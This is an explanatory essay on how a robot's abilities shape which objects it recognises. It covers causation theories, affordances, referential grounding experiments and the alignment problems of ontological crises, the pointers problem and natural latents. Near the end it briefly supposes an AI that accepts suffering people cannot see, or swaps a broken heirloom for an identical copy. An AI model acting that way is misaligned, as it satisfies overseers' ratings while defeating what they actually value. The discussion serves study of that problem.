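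The rule the robot learned for taking the bottle out of the cupboard depends heavily on its particular abilities and surroundings. The switch controlled a bright lamp inside the cupboard, and when the lamp was on, the robot could not recognise the tags that marked things in there. The rule therefore requires the switch to be off. A robot with a better camera might not need this condition. The rule also requires the robot's hands to be empty and the cooler to contain no bottle, rather than requiring a bottle to be in the cupboard. These conditions are equivalent in a room with only one bottle, but if there were a bottle in each place, the rule would wrongly imply that the robot could not pick up the one in the cupboard.

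Konidaris and colleagues call distinctions such as whether a door is open or closed "an invented abstraction", which a robot imposes on what it senses. This supports the idea that an agent's skills determine which divisions it needs. But the accuracy of the robot's symbols depends on facts it did not invent. For example, a fault in how the system compressed its images led the robot to learn, falsely, that driving to the cupboard flips the light switch about 4 per cent of the time.

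The skills also depended on people's judgement of what the objects were. The researchers had put tags on the bottle, the door handles and the switch so that the skills could locate them. The robot did not use the tags when it learned its symbols, but it learned those symbols from the effects of skills that already treated the bottle as one thing.

### Causes and agents

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about causes. In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed an agency theory of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes. On this theory, one event causes another if and only if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. They argue that people can explain what "cause" means by what agents can do, just as people can explain what "red" means by how things look to normal observers.

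An obvious problem is that agents cannot control every cause. Menzies and Price give the example of the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, which was caused by friction between continental plates that nobody can move. They answer that the earthquake resembles situations that people can manipulate, such as seismologists' simulations of moving plates, and that the relevant similarities are not causal. Someone who thinks objects are relative to an agent's abilities could similarly say that a boulder is an object because it resembles stones that people can lift.

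James Woodward, a philosopher who defends a rival theory in *Making Things Happen* (2003), objects that small models often fail to scale up, because a process that hardly matters in the model may be important at full size. To know that the model resembles the full-size case closely enough, we have to know that the same causal processes are at work in both, so Menzies and Price's explanation of causation already relies on the idea of causation.

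The objection applies to boulders too. If a lump of material doubles in every dimension, its weight increases eightfold but the area of any cross-section only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles. A ball of damp sand that holds together in the hand would collapse at the size of a house. To predict whether a boulder would move as a whole, we have to know what holds it together as well as what it looks like.

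Woodward's own theory keeps the usual condition that an intervention affects other things only through the thing it changes, but it does not require an agent. Frost or a falling branch can meet this condition, while some deliberate human actions do not. For example, an experimenter may freely choose to give patients a drug that does nothing, and the patients may recover because of the placebo effect rather than the drug.

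The same distinction shows a problem with defining units by what one agent can do. If a robot's only tool is a blade a metre wide, and a cup and a jug stand a few centimetres apart in front of it, every push moves both by the same amount. The definition therefore counts them as one unit for this robot, even though nothing joins them. But the blade moves the jug directly, not through the cup, so the push is not an intervention on the cup alone, and the robot fails to separate them only because its blade is too wide.

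Woodward also denies that being able to manipulate something could bring a causal relationship into existence, and calls the idea "a bizarre and magical way of thinking". Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replies that the agency theory does not imply this. People say that sunsets were red before anything had eyes, because they apply their actual standards of redness. In the same way, they can use a concept of cause that comes from their experience as agents to describe times and places without agents.

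Menzies and Price held that agents with different abilities would recognise the same range of causal relations, as long as they reasoned by analogy from what they could do to what they could not. They made an exception for beings that cannot act at all, like the intelligent trees that the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined. So a theory can tie causation to agency without making causes depend on an agent's strength. By similar reasoning, the 10-newton robot could see a come away from b, notice that a similar bond joins b to c, and infer that a harder pull would separate b from c.

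An intelligent tree cannot rearrange anything, so by the definition in the four-part example, the whole world is a single unit for it. It seems better to conclude that the tree's own actions give it no evidence about objects than that its world contains only one object.

Price has since come to believe that causation is relative in a deeper way. He imagines agents whose sense of time runs in the opposite direction, and who would disagree with people about which events are causes and which are effects. He compares this to how people on each side of a border call those on the other side foreigners. Foreigners are real, and researchers can find out where they live, but who counts as one depends on who is speaking. This source of relativity probably matters less for objects, because parts that separate in one direction of time join in the other, and their arrangement changes either way.

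A more ordinary example in the same paper does apply to objects. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, people do not hold a stranger in a distant city responsible, though the patient would have lived if the stranger had turned up with the drug, because they do not regard that as a serious possibility. Woodward accepts that such judgements depend partly on people's interests and beliefs, which makes ordinary causal claims slightly subjective. So do judgements about objects. Someone packing a lamp for a house move takes seriously the possibility of unscrewing the shade, but not of sawing through the stem, even with a saw in the garage. The person has the strength and tools to do both, but only the option of unscrewing the shade affects how many things go into the box.

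### Affordances

Something can depend on an agent and still be real. James Gibson, the psychologist who ran the experiment on recognising irregular solid shapes, used the word "affordance" for what an animal's surroundings offer it. A flat surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a toddler. In 1984 William Warren measured one affordance by asking short and tall people which steps they could climb without using their hands. Both groups judged steps climbable up to about 0.88 of their own leg length. By that ratio, a 70-centimetre step is climbable for someone whose legs are 90 centimetres long but not for someone whose legs are 75, and either person can confirm both facts with a tape measure.

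The units in the four-part example fit this pattern. The group {b, c, d} stays together under a pull of 10 newtons. This is a fact about the row and the pull, and the 50-newton robot can confirm it by pulling gently. The two robots contradict each other only if they report that there are two objects or three without stating the force.

Gibson described a detached object as one whose surface closes on itself, so that it can move without any surface tearing. By this description, whether an object is detached does not depend on an agent's abilities, although whether an animal can grasp it depends on the span of the animal's hand.

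### Whatever any physical process could separate

The definition can also keep manipulation by making objects depend on which interventions are physically possible, regardless of who can perform them, as Cohen proposes for causation. On this account, b is separable from c even in a world where all robots are weak, and giving a robot a bigger motor changes what it can do but not which objects exist. Planets also qualify as objects, since a large enough collision could move one.

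The account may need to allow some changes that are physically impossible. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any process that moved the moon, such as the approach of another massive body, might also disturb the tides directly. If so, no physical process can change the moon's pull without also affecting the tides in another way. Woodward argues that this does not matter, because people can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if only the moon's pull changed. By that standard, a planet is separately movable if people can use mechanics to determine what would happen if it alone were somewhere else.

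Every agent's repertoire is a subset of all physically possible actions, so by the refinement result, the units for the full set are at least as fine as any agent's. In the row, those units are fragments of a, b, c and d, just as they were fragments of a Lego block. The approach therefore gives an objective account of what can be separated and how much force it takes, but it gives no count of units until someone limits the actions.

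### Sinks and traffic signs

People supplied the missing limit when they built SpelkeBench, the test set for Spelke objects. Venkatesh and colleagues took most of the pictures from EntitySeg, a collection in which people had already outlined the entities. They used a standard classification of "stuff" and "things" to exclude sky and ground, but had to remove kitchen sinks, traffic signs and large fixtures by hand, describing these as "functionally immovable" in real-world settings.

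A traffic sign is bounded and cohesive, and although a passer-by can't move it with bare hands, a road worker with a spanner can take it down in one piece. The filter seems to reflect what people ordinarily do with each kind of thing. Weight was evidently not the deciding factor, because Venkatesh and colleagues give a car as an example of something that might respond to a push, and a car may weigh a hundred times as much as a steel sink.

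That is reasonable for a test of everyday manipulation, but it affects what the scores mean. A robot built to install kitchens would need to treat a sink as a separate object. On SpelkeBench, each sink it outlined would count as a false detection and lower its precision. A benchmark for that robot would need different outlines for the same photographs.

### What reduces the differences between agents

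Tools make weak agents more like strong ones. With an ideal lever, a robot that pushes with 10 newtons can apply 50 newtons to a load by pushing five times as far from the pivot as the load is, so it can find the same units as the stronger robot. With a suitable wrench, it might also unscrew d. By the refinement result, each added tool leaves an agent's division the same or makes it finer, and agents that can use all the same tools will find the same units. However, having more tools does not determine when an agent should stop dividing, and two robots with a full workshop could both break the row into splinters.

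Agents can also learn from what others do. In a passage that Price quotes, Woodward distinguishes agents by how far they generalise from their own actions. The most limited kind learns what follows from its own actions but does not realise that the same relationships hold when others act. A more capable kind realises this, and the most capable also recognises the same relationships in nature when no agent is involved.

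If the 10-newton robot learns only from its own actions, it gains nothing by watching another robot unscrew d. If it can learn from other robots' actions, it can add that division to its own and get {a}, {b, c} and {d}. If it can also learn from events that no agent causes, it can use the evidence of a fall. The dependence of objects on ability is therefore most troublesome for a robot that learns only from its own grasps, like the one that labelled anything it could not lift as part of the table.

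Predicting motion makes it possible to identify objects that are not moving at the time. SpelkeNet's predictions are not limited to what any one body can do, but they depend on what the people and machines in its training videos usually move. If nobody in those videos ever takes down a traffic sign, the network is unlikely to predict that one could move.

These remedies work because all the agents act on the same physical bonds. A given bond breaks at the same force for any robot that pulls in the same way, so the robots can learn from each other's results about the three bond strengths. The 10-newton robot's trials show that the bond between a and b breaks below 10 newtons and that the bond between b and c needs more than 10. The 50-newton robot's trials show that the bond between b and c breaks below 50 and that a straight pull of 50 does not separate c from d. Together, the trials place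 the strength of the middle bond between 10 and 50 newtons, which neither robot could have established alone.

Robots with different jobs could still count objects differently even if they measured every bond exactly. If c is steel and d is plastic, a robot that packs parcels can treat {c, d} as one thing to wrap, but a robot that sorts materials for recycling has to treat them as two.

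## How a human and an AI can refer to the same object when their abilities differ

A robot that packs parcels and a robot that sorts recycling can each count objects in its own way. But when a person tells one of them to fetch something, the person and the robot have to take the words to mean the same object. The same is true when the person points at something or sets a goal, such as keeping a particular vase intact.

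The person and the robot don't need to represent an object in the same way. One may know a cup by the chip in its rim and the other by its place on the shelf, and a request will still work if both identify the same cup whenever the request matters. They also need some reason to believe that they have identified the same one. The psychologist Herbert Clark calls the knowledge and beliefs that two speakers mutually hold "common ground". In his account, they build it up as one presents something and the other gives evidence of having understood.

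### What pointing leaves open

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagines a linguist learning a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

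The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. To ask this, the linguist must already have translated "same". If the word translated as "same" means "belongs to the same animal as", the answer will be yes even if "gavagai" means a rabbit part. Quine concluded that behaviour alone can never determine what "gavagai" refers to.

Moving an object narrows down what a word could mean. If the speaker picks up the rabbit and says "gavagai" again, the word probably doesn't include the grass it was sitting on. Pushing the rabbit can't show whether the word means the rabbit or its undetached parts, but this doesn't matter for a robot that has to fetch one, because it would bring back the same animal either way. A robot needs to distinguish two meanings if they would make it fetch different pieces of matter, and somebody can often show that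 difference by moving one piece without the other. Quine's argument and the research on interactive perception developed separately, so this connection is an inference.

### Finer, coarser and crossing units

An AI's units are the groups of parts that none of its actions can rearrange. A unit may be only part of one of the person's objects, contain several of them, or combine parts of different objects.

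If the AI can do everything the person can and more, its units will be at least as fine as the person's. Every object that the person can move separately is then some group of the AI's units, but the AI has to learn which group. Ten units can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty groups. If the person points to one unit, 512 groups remain. If the units lie in a row and the person's objects are always unbroken stretches of it, there are only 55 candidates before the person points and 28 after they point to the fourth unit. Knowing what people's objects are usually like therefore helps the AI more than the pointing does.

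The AI could also ask ten questions, one about each unit. A demonstration may be quicker. If the person lifts the object, the AI can see which units rise, and that may be enough to pick out one group from the 1,023. The lift picks out the wrong group if something else rises with the object, such as a spoon left in the cup.

If the AI's units are coarser than the person's, it cannot refer to some of the person's objects. Suppose the person distinguishes a cup, a saucer and a spoon, while the AI treats the cup and saucer as one unit. The person can refer to seven groups of these things, counting single items as groups. The AI can refer to only three: the cup with its saucer, the spoon, and everything together. In general, an AI can refer to a human object only if each of the AI's units lies wholly inside or wholly outside that object.

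When a person's units partly overlap with a robot's, neither can refer to the other's units. For example, a jar with a stiff lid stands on a sticky mat. The person can peel off the mat but cannot turn the lid, so the person's units are the mat, and the jar with its lid. The robot can unscrew the lid but cannot peel off the mat, so its units are the lid, and the jar with its mat. Both can refer only to all three parts together. If each learns from watching the other, both can distinguish the lid, the jar and the mat.

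These limits apply to an AI that can describe objects only by the units it has found through its own actions. Sripada and colleagues' robot instead gets its outlines from a program that searches for named things, so it might outline a cup that it had never separated from a saucer. But the robot could not learn from the outline whether the two can be separated.

### "Bring me the cup"

Suppose a robot with a wide gripper has only moved a cup by lifting its saucer. The cup and saucer have never moved relative to each other, so the robot treats them as one unit. When a person says, "Bring me the cup," the robot matches "cup" to the only unit of about the right shape and brings the cup on its saucer, and the person thanks it.

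This apparent success can strengthen the misunderstanding. Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that "the cup" means the whole unit or only some part of it. A person who means the whole unit will always accept the cup and saucer together, but a person who means only the cup might still accept them with probability 0.8, since an extra saucer does little harm. By Bayes' rule, one acceptance raises the probability that "the cup" means the whole unit from 0.5 to 0.56, and five raise it to 0.75.

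A request to bring the cup and leave the saucer would expose the mistake. If the robot has kept some probability for the narrower meaning of "cup", it can correct itself. But if its model treats the cup and saucer as one unit without parts, the right meaning starts with a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no number of complaints can raise it. The robot also can't ask whether the person wants the saucer too, because its model doesn't distinguish the saucer from the cup.

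Asking questions therefore suits a robot whose units are too fine, but one whose units are too coarse needs to see or do something new. The person can lift the cup off while the robot watches, or the robot can try pulling on the handle. If its gripper cannot lift the cup separately, the robot can explain that it has to bring both objects and let the person decide.

### Robots that build a shared vocabulary

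Steels (2001), in *Language Games for Autonomous Robots*, describes experiments on whether machines that see a scene differently can agree on words without a ready-made dictionary. In his guessing game, a speaker tries to draw a listener's attention to one object, the topic. Each player has a private list of links between words and meanings, and each link has a score for how well it has worked. A simplified game runs as follows:

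1. The players direct their attention to the same small area.
2. The speaker looks for a feature that the topic has and the other objects lack, such as being white when everything else is blue. It then says the word with the highest score for that feature.
3. The listener applies its own meaning of the word to what it sees and points to the object that fits. If the word is new, the speaker points to the topic, and the listener stores a guess at the meaning.
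4. If the listener has pointed to the topic, both players raise the score of the link they used and lower the scores of its competitors. If it has pointed to something else, they lower the score of the link they used and the speaker gives more help.

In the Talking Heads experiment, the players were programs that controlled pairs of movable cameras aimed at whiteboards with coloured shapes pasted on them. The programs travelled over the internet between installations in different places. When a program could not find a feature that set the shape being discussed apart from the others, it added new distinctions at random and later dropped those that did not help. Over three months, the programs played nearly half a million games. They coined thousands of words and settled on a stable core of 300.

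The method works because the scenes keep changing. Suppose the speaker uses a word for "blue" and the listener takes it to mean "furthest left". If each scene has four shapes in random positions, one of them blue, the blue shape will be furthest left in a quarter of the games. The wrong meaning has a 1 in 64 chance of succeeding three times in a row. The game cannot rule out a wrong meaning that coincides with the right one in every scene, as "undetached rabbit part" does with "rabbit" in Quine's example.

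Many later experiments repeated and extended this result. *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers it well established that a population of agents can build a shared vocabulary from such local exchanges, and lists further experiments on colours, spatial relations and actions. In *Symbol grounding in communicative mobile robots*, Vogt had two robots start with no categories or names and build both as they played. In *The Grounded Naming Game*, Steels and Loetzsch (2012) had agents develop proper names for individual objects.

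Physical robots made the task harder. Loetzsch (2014), in *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots*, concluded that the usual methods scaled poorly and could not handle what real robots perceive, and proposed a more flexible way of representing meanings. A robot that uses proper names must also recognise the same object when it looks different, for instance after somebody turns it round. One heuristic Loetzsch considers for this is observing objects as they change.

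These experiments provide less evidence about agreeing on where objects begin and end. Steels points out that two robots with different views of a scene often divide it into different segments. But the shapes in Talking Heads were stuck to a board, so no player could move them. If both cameras merged two touching shapes into one, the players could name the merged shape successfully and never discover the error. The players had different viewpoints and had played different games, but they could all do the same things to the shapes.

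### People and robots that see differently

Liu, Fang and Chai (2012), in *Towards Mediating Shared Perceptual Basis in Situated Dialogue*, studied a larger mismatch by giving two people, a director and a matcher, different versions of the same picture. The director saw ordinary things such as fruit and office supplies, while the matcher saw a version redrawn from the output of simple vision programs. If the programs mistook an apple for a pear, the matcher saw a pear in the same place, with the apple's colour and size. The director had to tell the matcher the secret names of certain objects.

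Three pairs of people worked through eight pictures each, with 177 named objects in all. The vision programs represented nine of these correctly. They misidentified or failed to identify 150, and missed the other 18 or merged them with neighbours. Merged objects are an example of units that are too coarse.

People coped by describing one object at a time, waiting for agreement, and using that object to locate the next. Some matchers also volunteered what they saw. One asked whether there were only three items in a row, which would have revealed a difference if the director had counted four.

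Liu and colleagues then tested a program in the matcher's role. It represents the conversation as a graph, with a node for each thing the director mentions and links for relations such as "to the left of". A second graph represents what the vision programs detected. The program looks for the match between the two graphs with the lowest total penalty. Each property or relation that fits with a score of p adds −ln p to the penalty, so a worse fit adds more. The program may also leave a node unmatched.

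Suppose the director mentions a red cherry to the left of an apple, but the vision programs have labeled the cherry a plum and a red button elsewhere a cherry. The real cherry scores 0.2 for the word "cherry" and the button scores 0.9, while both score 0.8 for "red". The program adds the negative natural logarithms of each object's scores and chooses the object with the lower total. For these two words alone, the totals are 1.83 for the cherry and 0.33 for the button, so the program would choose the button. If the cherry scores 0.9 for "left of the apple" and the button scores 0.05, the totals become 1.94 and 3.32, and the program correctly chooses the cherry.

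Using relations had a similar effect in the experiment:

| What the vision programs did with the object | Objects | Correct using properties only | Correct using properties and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified it correctly | 9 | 67% | 78% |
| Misidentified it or did not identify it | 150 | 39% | 66% |
| Missed it or merged it with another | 18 | 33% | 44% |

Relations compensated for many wrong labels, but the evidence that they compensate for wrong divisions is weak, because there were only 18 wrongly divided objects and the program gained just two correct answers. When the program had missed an object altogether, it could at most detect that the description matched nothing it had found. Its task was also easier than a working robot's, because people had annotated the meaning of the director's sentences by hand.

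*Modeling Collaborative Referring for Situated Referential Grounding* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2013) studied conversations between people, in which the partner with the poorer view again tended to volunteer descriptions. *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (Chai, She and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a robot should do this too. Each of 24 people faced a small humanoid robot, NAO, across a table with ten everyday objects and tried to teach it the secret names of six of them. Each person did this with four sets of objects, which gave 96 conversations.

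The researchers controlled how many objects the robot could recognise. In half of the conversations, it only accepted or rejected what the person said, with a reply such as "Got it". In the other half, it also described the object it had in mind, for instance as an orange bottle. A conversation ended when the person believed the robot had learned all six names, or when the robot had learned nothing for three minutes.

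| Objects the robot could not recognise | Robot's replies | People who believed they had succeeded | Average names correct in those conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 30% | Brief | 17 of 24 | 3.5 of 6 |
| 10% or 30% | With a description | 6 of 24 | 3.7 of 6 |
| 60% or 90% | Brief | 14 of 24 | 2.4 of 6 |
| 60% or 90% | With a description | 6 of 24 | 3.7 of 6 |

When the robot recognised few objects and gave brief replies, 14 people believed they had taught it six names, but it had learned fewer than half of them on average. Chai and colleagues conclude that a simple acceptance can create a false impression of understanding, and that a description may correct this impression.

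The evidence that descriptions improve real understanding is mixed. Across the automatic conversations, their effect on the number of correct names fell just short of significance (p = 0.083). The researchers then repeated the 53 unfinished tasks with a person correcting the robot's interpretation of language. This time, descriptions clearly helped when the robot recognised few objects, raising the average from 3.25 to 4.5 correct names, but not when it recognised most of them. In the automatic conversations, descriptions also made it harder for the robot to keep track of which object the person was talking about, so some people may have failed to finish because the robot lost track of the object rather than because it had exposed a misunderstanding.

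An object that the robot could not recognise still appeared to it as a single thing with a colour and a position. The experiment therefore tested wrong labels more than wrong divisions between objects, and nobody moved the objects. *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2016) lists action, along with perception and reasoning, among the abilities in which people and robots differ. Descriptions could plausibly help with differences in action too. If a robot says it is bringing a white thing 15 centimetres across, the person may realise that this includes the saucer.

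Current vision and language models recognise household objects much better than these robots did, so the error rates are out of date, but false agreement is still a problem. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) is designed to test whether a person and an AI actually understand each other. It looks for harmful patterns, including replies that give no real evidence of understanding and conversations that leave the person to do most of the work of reaching it.

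### When a goal depends on an object

If a robot misunderstands a request for a cup, the person can send it back for the right one. A lasting goal carries more risk because the AI may later change how it divides up the world. An agent's ontology is the set of states and things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces its ontology, a goal stated in terms of the old one may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

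De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The goal could instead be defined by the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and the inputs are only a proxy for it.

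He proposes translating the goal instead. A program searches for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states, and another map back. With good maps, the agent can translate a state into the other model, predict an action's effect there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as it would without translating. The two models should also predict similar sensory inputs. If U gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)), averaged over the possible old states when φ is uncertain.

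In de Blanc's small test, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. Its model of the corridor starts with four positions and is then updated to five. In the best of ten runs, the program mapped the new right-hand end to the old one, so the goal carried over. It mapped the new middle position to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half.

This method assumes that the agent's possible actions and sensory signals stay the same. De Blanc leaves open what to do when somebody replaces the agent's motors or sensors, which could change the objects it finds. Suppose a robot that treats a cup and saucer as one unit is given the goal of keeping "the cup" on a shelf. Its model has two relevant states, with the unit either on the shelf or off it. A new gripper then lets the robot move the cup and saucer separately, so there are now four states. The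 states in which both are on the shelf or both are off it are easy to translate. But the old model doesn't determine whether the goal is met when only the cup or only the saucer is on the shelf, although the person who set the goal would say that only the cup matters.

John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that asking people to rate outcomes may not be enough, because what they value depends on latent variables in their own models of the world, which they do not observe directly. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows him pictures of two possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide in an obscure country. He would prefer the other world, but if the pictures do not draw attention to the genocide, he will probably rank the two about equally. A shorter restatement, *the pointers problem distilled*, warns that an AI guided only by such rankings would treat suffering as acceptable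 when people cannot see it.

Suppose a robot breaks an heirloom cup and replaces it with an identical one. The owner would rate photographs from before and after equally, but would object on learning what had happened, because they value that particular cup and its history. To protect the cup, the robot must represent it as an object that persists over time.

### Variables that different learners can share

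In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee a translation between two models. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who each explain their observations with their own latent variables. The theorem makes three assumptions.

- Alice and Bob agree on a way to divide some of their observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂.
- They assign the same probabilities to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
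- Each learner's latent variable explains the whole connection between the parts. Once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. This condition is called mediation.

Given these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. A variable satisfies redundancy if its value can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

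One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. You can estimate the temperature closely from either of two separate regions, which is redundancy. Once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one region tells you almost nothing more about the other, which is mediation.

In one direction, if each part alone determines Alice's variable, the parts share that information. Bob's variable explains everything the parts share, so it must contain Alice's. In the other direction, Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each part determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

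The result also tolerates some error. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer as the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's answer. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines that answer to within about 0.12 bits.

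The position of a rigid object seems to be a good candidate for a natural latent. If X₁ is a view of the left half of a cup and X₂ is a view of the right half, either view shows where the cup is. This is an inference from the definitions, but it suggests why different learners might agree about things that move as a unit.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has no conditions on actions, but a difference in what two learners can do may give them different data, and that can break the conditions it does have. If the robot has only ever moved the cup and its saucer together, the saucer's position always determines the cup's in its data. In the person's experience, the cup might be off its saucer a tenth of the time, in any of eight equally likely places, so the saucer's position leaves 0.77 bits of uncertainty about the cup's. The person and the robot then assign different probabilities to what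 they will see, so the theorem does not apply.

Watching the person's kitchen for long enough can restore the agreement, because the robot can learn the same probabilities even if only the person can lift the cup. The learners need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. They don't need to agree beforehand on what the objects are, because the two parts could be the left and right halves of a picture, or earlier and later observations.

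But learners who assign the same probabilities to everything they will observe may still disagree about the effects of actions, such as whether lifting the cup off the waiter's tray would move the jug. The theorem could perhaps be extended by requiring its conditions to hold separately for each action. The extended theorem would still not explain how the learners could come to agree about an action that only one of them can perform.

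The learners must also find the translation, even when one is guaranteed to exist. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents. For an AI with ten units, that could again mean finding the right group among 1,023 possible ones.

### How much agreement to expect

Wentworth and Lorell argue that minds often arrive at similar concepts. Babies can learn a word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. Artificial neural networks contain many features that people can interpret, and different networks seem to develop similar representations.

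Shared physics also makes agreement more likely, because the bond between two parts has the same strength whoever tests it. Human-made surroundings help too, because people design lids, drawers and handles to move where a hand can move them, with about the force a hand can supply. A robot in a kitchen therefore works with things already divided up for human use, and if it learns from videos of people at work, it sees those divisions repeatedly.

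But much of this evidence comes from people, who have similar bodies, or from networks trained on pictures and text that people produced, so it gives little reason to expect the same agreement from an AI that learns mainly through a very different body. A machine that assembles parts under a microscope may separate things that nobody has named. New tools can also change which things an AI treats as units after it has reached an agreement with a person, the case that de Blanc left open.

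If the machine's units are finer than the person's, disagreements should be easier to repair, because the person can teach the machine which parts belong together. This is harder if the machine's units are coarser. For example, an AI that has only used a crane to move sealed shipping containers has no unit for a suitcase inside one. Rewording a request for the suitcase will not help until the AI learns, from someone else or by opening a container, that there are separate things inside.
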